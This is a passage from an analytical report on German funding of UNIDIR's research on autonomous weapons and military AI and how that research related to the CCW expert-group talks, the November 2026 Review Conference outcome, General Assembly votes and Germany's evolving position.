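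Existing checks might miss the problem too. International law requires many states to review the legality of new weapons, but a review of the finished weapon in one known setting may reveal little about its training data or its behaviour elsewhere. UNIDIR therefore divided responsibility among several groups. Developers can change the algorithms. Military buyers can set standards or demand details of the training data, and regulators can ban or restrict systems and require tests. Operators can refuse to use a weapon in settings it was not designed for. The primer ends with questions for delegates, including how outsiders could trust weapon reviews that states conduct in secret.

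The five mechanisms are general enough to apply to weapons, but the primer's weapon examples are all hypothetical, so they cannot show how much harm bias would do in war. That evidence was still scarce in October 2025, when Germany's UN mission held an event on the same subject with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI's concept note, *Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), described the topic as "largely underexplored".

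### The AI primer

Primer no. 8 has no confirmed German funding, but it was the technical introduction that UNIDIR wrote for CCW delegates. It explains machine learning in plain terms and distinguishes intelligence from autonomy, which people often confuse. Intelligence is a system's ability to work out the best way to reach its goals, and autonomy is its freedom to act on them. A chess grandmaster with tied hands, for example, is very intelligent but has little autonomy. Greater intelligence alone does not make a machine more autonomous, because people decide how much freedom to give it.

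UNIDIR warned that the 2018 primer was a snapshot, and its description of AI as limited to single narrow tasks is now out of date. Its distinction between intelligence and autonomy has held up better, and UNIDIR repeated it in a 2021 digest that matched its research to the GGE's topics.

### Later work with unconfirmed funding

Evidence of German funding is much weaker after 2018. A UNIDIR catalogue describes 16 more publications on AI and autonomy from 2019 to 2023 but lists no funders. The only lead is on a website of product manuals, which reproduces a UNIDIR acknowledgement crediting Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and another donor with funding the whole Security and Technology Programme. The manual's title includes the words "human machine", so the text may come from UNIDIR's 2022 report on human-machine interfaces in autonomous weapons, but this is a guess.

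If the acknowledgement is genuine, Germany was giving the programme softly earmarked money at some point, and some of it may have supported every study the programme produced in that period. Without a date, nobody can say which studies those were. Germany's part in the following work is therefore unconfirmed:

- *Known Unknowns* (2021) deals with data. Autonomous systems need information that is complete, accurate and similar to what their developers used in testing, and war makes all of this difficult. UNIDIR concluded that some failures are certain to happen even though nobody can foresee what they will be.
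- For its table-top exercises on the human element, UNIDIR brought together 198 experts from 75 countries between September 2020 and June 2021. They discussed the technical, military and legal effects of adding autonomy at different steps in choosing and attacking a target.
- *AI and International Security* (2023) maps the risks of AI, including misuse and escalation. It was the first phase of a project on confidence-building measures, the steps states take to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding. The second phase was to consider what those measures might be.
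- The AI Policy Portal is UNIDIR's online collection of national policies on military AI.
- *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), by Afina, draws on UNIDIR's regional consultations of 2025. UNIDIR's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda*, from 2025, covers AI in national and regional plans under that agenda.

*Known Unknowns* clearly continues the earlier work on accidents and training data, which makes German support plausible. But the shared subject is not evidence that Germany funded it, especially since the Netherlands and Switzerland had backed the project first. Germany's support for the 2025 AI conference also does not establish that it paid for any of that year's publications.

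## How the research reached the CCW and the General Assembly

Only states can submit working papers to the CCW, so UNIDIR's research has to reach the talks in other ways, most directly through speaking. At the GGE's first session, from 13 to 17 November 2017, UNIDIR made a statement in the opening debate and supplied one of the experts for the last day's panel. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017) records both appearances. It was written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that want new law on autonomous weapons.

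UNIDIR's staff also hold side events around the official meetings, run exercises in which delegates work through a fictional scenario, and write papers to match the agenda. They brief the UN's regional groups every quarter. They can also advise a chair or a delegation in private, though outsiders can trace little of this advice.

### A German-funded side event

The best-documented link between German funding and a CCW meeting is "Future Scenarios", a side event in the phase of UNIDIR's autonomy project that the Foreign Office supported. UNIDIR scheduled it for Tuesday 14 November 2017, the second day of the GGE session, in Room XXIV of the UN's Geneva offices. One session began at 8:30 and the other ran over lunch, between the official morning panel on military effects and the afternoon panel on law and ethics.

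In its invitation, UNIDIR explained that delegates had no shared idea of what future autonomous weapons would look like and disagreed about how soon they would arrive. The moderators, Kerstin Vignard and Paul Scharre, therefore planned to present hypothetical weapons in three time frames: the near term, five years ahead and 15 years ahead. UNIDIR wanted delegates to think about questions such as these:

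- Which innovations would change their estimate of when autonomous weapons would appear?
- Would a small increase in autonomy change their legal, strategic or ethical judgement of a weapon?
- Could a civilian breakthrough end up in weapons in a way nobody had expected?

UNIDIR described the scenarios as plausible futures, not forecasts, and the invitation did not ask delegates to agree on anything.

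Timing also mattered in the official debate. British and American diplomats said it was too early for a ban, and Israel's delegation cited the "futuristic nature" of the weapons. But Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland worried about limiting the discussion to future technologies. Scenarios that started with the near term were relevant to this dispute but did not settle it.

There is no sign that the event changed the outcome. States had submitted their nine working papers, including a joint one from France and Germany, before the session, so none could have drawn on the event. In the conclusions of its report, the Group chose three areas of work for 2018: how to characterize the weapons, how people and machines interact, and what options states had for dealing with the risks. None of these explicitly covers scenarios or time frames. The first two overlap with UNIDIR's research, but governments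 were already arguing about definitions and human control before Germany funded any of it. It is unknown whether any delegation used the scenarios in a later national paper.

### Later routes

UNIDIR's table-top exercises of 2020 and 2021 took scenarios further by having participants work through an attack step by step. Its 2021 digest for the GGE was more modest, but it saved delegates from searching through years of publications.

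In a separate process, the First Committee passed a resolution in 2024 asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI. The United Nations reported that he was to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. UNIDIR used the two-day Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in 2025 to help states prepare their replies. This help probably matters less to Germany, which pays for its own research project in Hamburg, than to a country whose Geneva mission has a handful of diplomats.

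Before the February 2026 REAIM summit, UNIDIR held regional consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, where it exchanged information with participants. It later drew on these consultations for its own research. At the summit, UNIDIR launched a proposed framework for how companies should behave when they develop AI for armed forces.

The evidence of German funding for these activities is thin after 2017:

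| Activity | Germany's part |
|---|---|
| Side event on future scenarios, 2017 | Foreign Office supported the project phase |
| Table-top exercises, 2020–21 | Unconfirmed |
| Digest for the GGE, 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| Global Conference, 2025 | German government says it supported the event |
| Regional consultations, 2025 | Unconfirmed |

"Supported" probably means that the conference received money, but it could also mean speakers or political backing. When UNIDIR described the conference and the consultations to the General Assembly, it did not name a funder for either.

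### The text the GGE agreed

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised as the talks went on. By the end of 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally described the weapons as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The GGE held its last two sessions under its mandate on 2–6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

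The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, and a machine-made transcript survives in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed five parts:

- a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- a statement that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to them;
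- a requirement of control and human judgement, so that their use complies with the law;
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

States left open whether these elements would become a treaty. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards treaty talks.

Reaching consensus required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Brazil said the final version left out the need for reliable, predictable weapons and for traceability in their use, which every earlier version had included. It also thought the language on prohibitions had been weakened. Mexico would have liked better guarantees of predictability and firmer provisions against bias.

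Predictability and bias are also central to the German-funded papers. Nobody has shown that this research helped to put predictability into the earlier drafts, and any influence it had was not enough to keep predictability in the text. Part of the idea survived in the measures on risk, which In den Bosch said rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

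A footnote to UNIDIR in a national paper would show only that a diplomat had found the research useful, perhaps to support a position the government already held. Showing that the research changed a text would require stronger evidence, such as a draft that moved towards a UNIDIR recommendation and a delegate who gave the research as a reason. That evidence is missing for autonomous weapons. In den Bosch thanked the UN, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society and academia for their contributions, but did not mention UNIDIR by name. A year earlier, in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 parties to the convention had credited the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations with improving the text.

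UNIDIR is more specific about its influence in fields other than AI. In its account of 2025, it reported that the Secretary-General had acknowledged its digital tool for tracking arms flows in a report to the Security Council. It also reported that states had echoed its recommendations in the outcome statement of a conference on explosive weapons in towns and cities, which comes closer to changing a text than an acknowledgement does. For AI, it gave figures on reach: more than 250 applications from 90 states for its Women in AI Fellowship, and more than 60,000 views of its AI and cyber policy portals. UNIDIR depends on donations, so it has good reason to report any influence on the GGE. It reported none, but the Group was still negotiating in 2025, so this is only weak evidence that there was none.

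### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The next decision was up to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Most governments wanted to move on from discussion. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations.

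Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. American diplomats, who were less blunt, wanted several more years, more meetings and expert subgroups. They named issues that the GGE had not had time to finish, such as when states should review a modified weapon. India asked for time to keep deliberating. Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would not solve any of the outstanding issues.

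The conference overran into Saturday 21 November. In the end, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the wording shrank:

| Time | Proposed wording |
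|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

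According to Løvold, Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account is corridor talk, but his version of the result agrees with the news report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

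Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the 128 parties, at least 65, agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft, so a proposal might just have enough support. But a government that wants to negotiate may not want to do so over Russian and American objections. Singapore argued against haste because a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out.

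### The General Assembly

The majorities in the General Assembly are large. The First Committee treats autonomous weapons and military AI in separate resolutions:

| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

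Austria and 30 co-sponsors tabled the 2025 text on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots, the text noted the Secretary-General's calls to negotiate a binding instrument with a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some systems and regulate others. Support rose in 2026, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution on military AI in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States also voted against it in 2025. The number of votes in favour hardly changed, but the United States and Russia, which campaigners blame for the weak result in Geneva, were now both outvoted in New York. A large minority abstained on nuclear command and control, which suggests that governments find it easier to endorse principles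 for military AI in general than to discuss this particular use.

### Germany's position

Germany's view of autonomous weapons has changed since it began funding UNIDIR's research on them. In 2017 Germany and France argued that a ban was premature and proposed a non-binding political declaration, followed by a code of conduct. The EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the idea. Campaigners instead wanted a treaty banning the weapons by the end of 2019.

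By September 2025, Germany had joined a statement that Brazil delivered in the GGE on behalf of 39 parties. They called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" for negotiations and said they were ready to begin them within the CCW. They also endorsed the two-tier approach, so Germany now accepted that some autonomous weapons should be illegal. They referred to negotiating "an instrument" but did not say whether it had to be binding.

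Germany sounded more cautious at the preparatory meeting a year later. Its delegate said Germany would have liked more in the GGE's report but called the outcome an "excellent result", given how much states had disagreed. Several other states, including Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland, called for negotiations in their statements on the subject. The German delegate spoke of "advancing and deepening our collective work on a meaningful instrument" and insisted that the CCW was the right place for it.

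Germany had also written a paper with Belgium, France and Singapore on the options for the next mandate. These ranged from continuing the existing talks, which Brazil rejected outright, to using Article 8. Belgium later joined the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November, but Germany did not. Germany may still have supported the proposal, which Løvold reported had the backing of a clear majority. Its decision not to sponsor the proposal fits the government's description of itself as a bridge-builder, since a country can mediate more easily when it hasn't sponsored one side's text.

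### Could a donor steer the research?

Germany therefore pays for research on a negotiation in which it has its own position. It is not the only such funder, since the Netherlands also funded the autonomy project and later chaired the GGE. This raises the question of how well UNIDIR's safeguards would work if one of these governments wanted a particular conclusion.

The statute bans governments from giving instructions, including an order to change a conclusion. Even without such an order, researchers whose contracts depend on the next grant might avoid findings they expect the donor to dislike. There is no evidence that this happened with German money, though it would be hard to detect.

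The Board of Trustees approves the programme of work, but a donor can still pick the projects it likes and leave the others without money.

UNIDIR also had 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, who disagree about most of what the institute studies. A report that obviously served one donor would damage the institute's standing with the others. But the donors give unequal amounts, and having many of them does less to protect the independence of a project that depends on one government, as Phase III of the autonomy work may have done.

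The papers are a better test of whether Germany funded the research to gain support for its 2017 proposal for a political declaration. The obvious place for such support was the primer on algorithmic bias, which UNIDIR published in 2018 with Germany as the only named funder. The primer ends with questions for delegates and does not argue for a declaration. It also lists bans among the measures open to regulators, although Germany considered a ban premature at the time.

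The earlier paper on accidents, which Germany helped to fund, fits less easily with German policy because it casts doubt on human supervision as a safeguard. In 2025 Germany and its partners made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a key principle. The two positions are compatible, since a safeguard can be necessary without being enough, but the paper is plainly more sceptical about human supervision than Germany and its partners were.

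A critic could argue, with some justification, that papers full of complications and open questions suit any government that would rather keep talking than accept a ban. The primer gives a cautious diplomat plenty of reasons to ask for another round of expert discussions. But UNIDIR was already writing this way in 2014, when the Dutch and Swiss governments were the only named funders, so the style predates German funding. It is harder to judge whether that funding influenced the choice of subjects, because the Foreign Office may have turned down other proposals before it agreed to fund Phase III, and the published papers don't show what those were.
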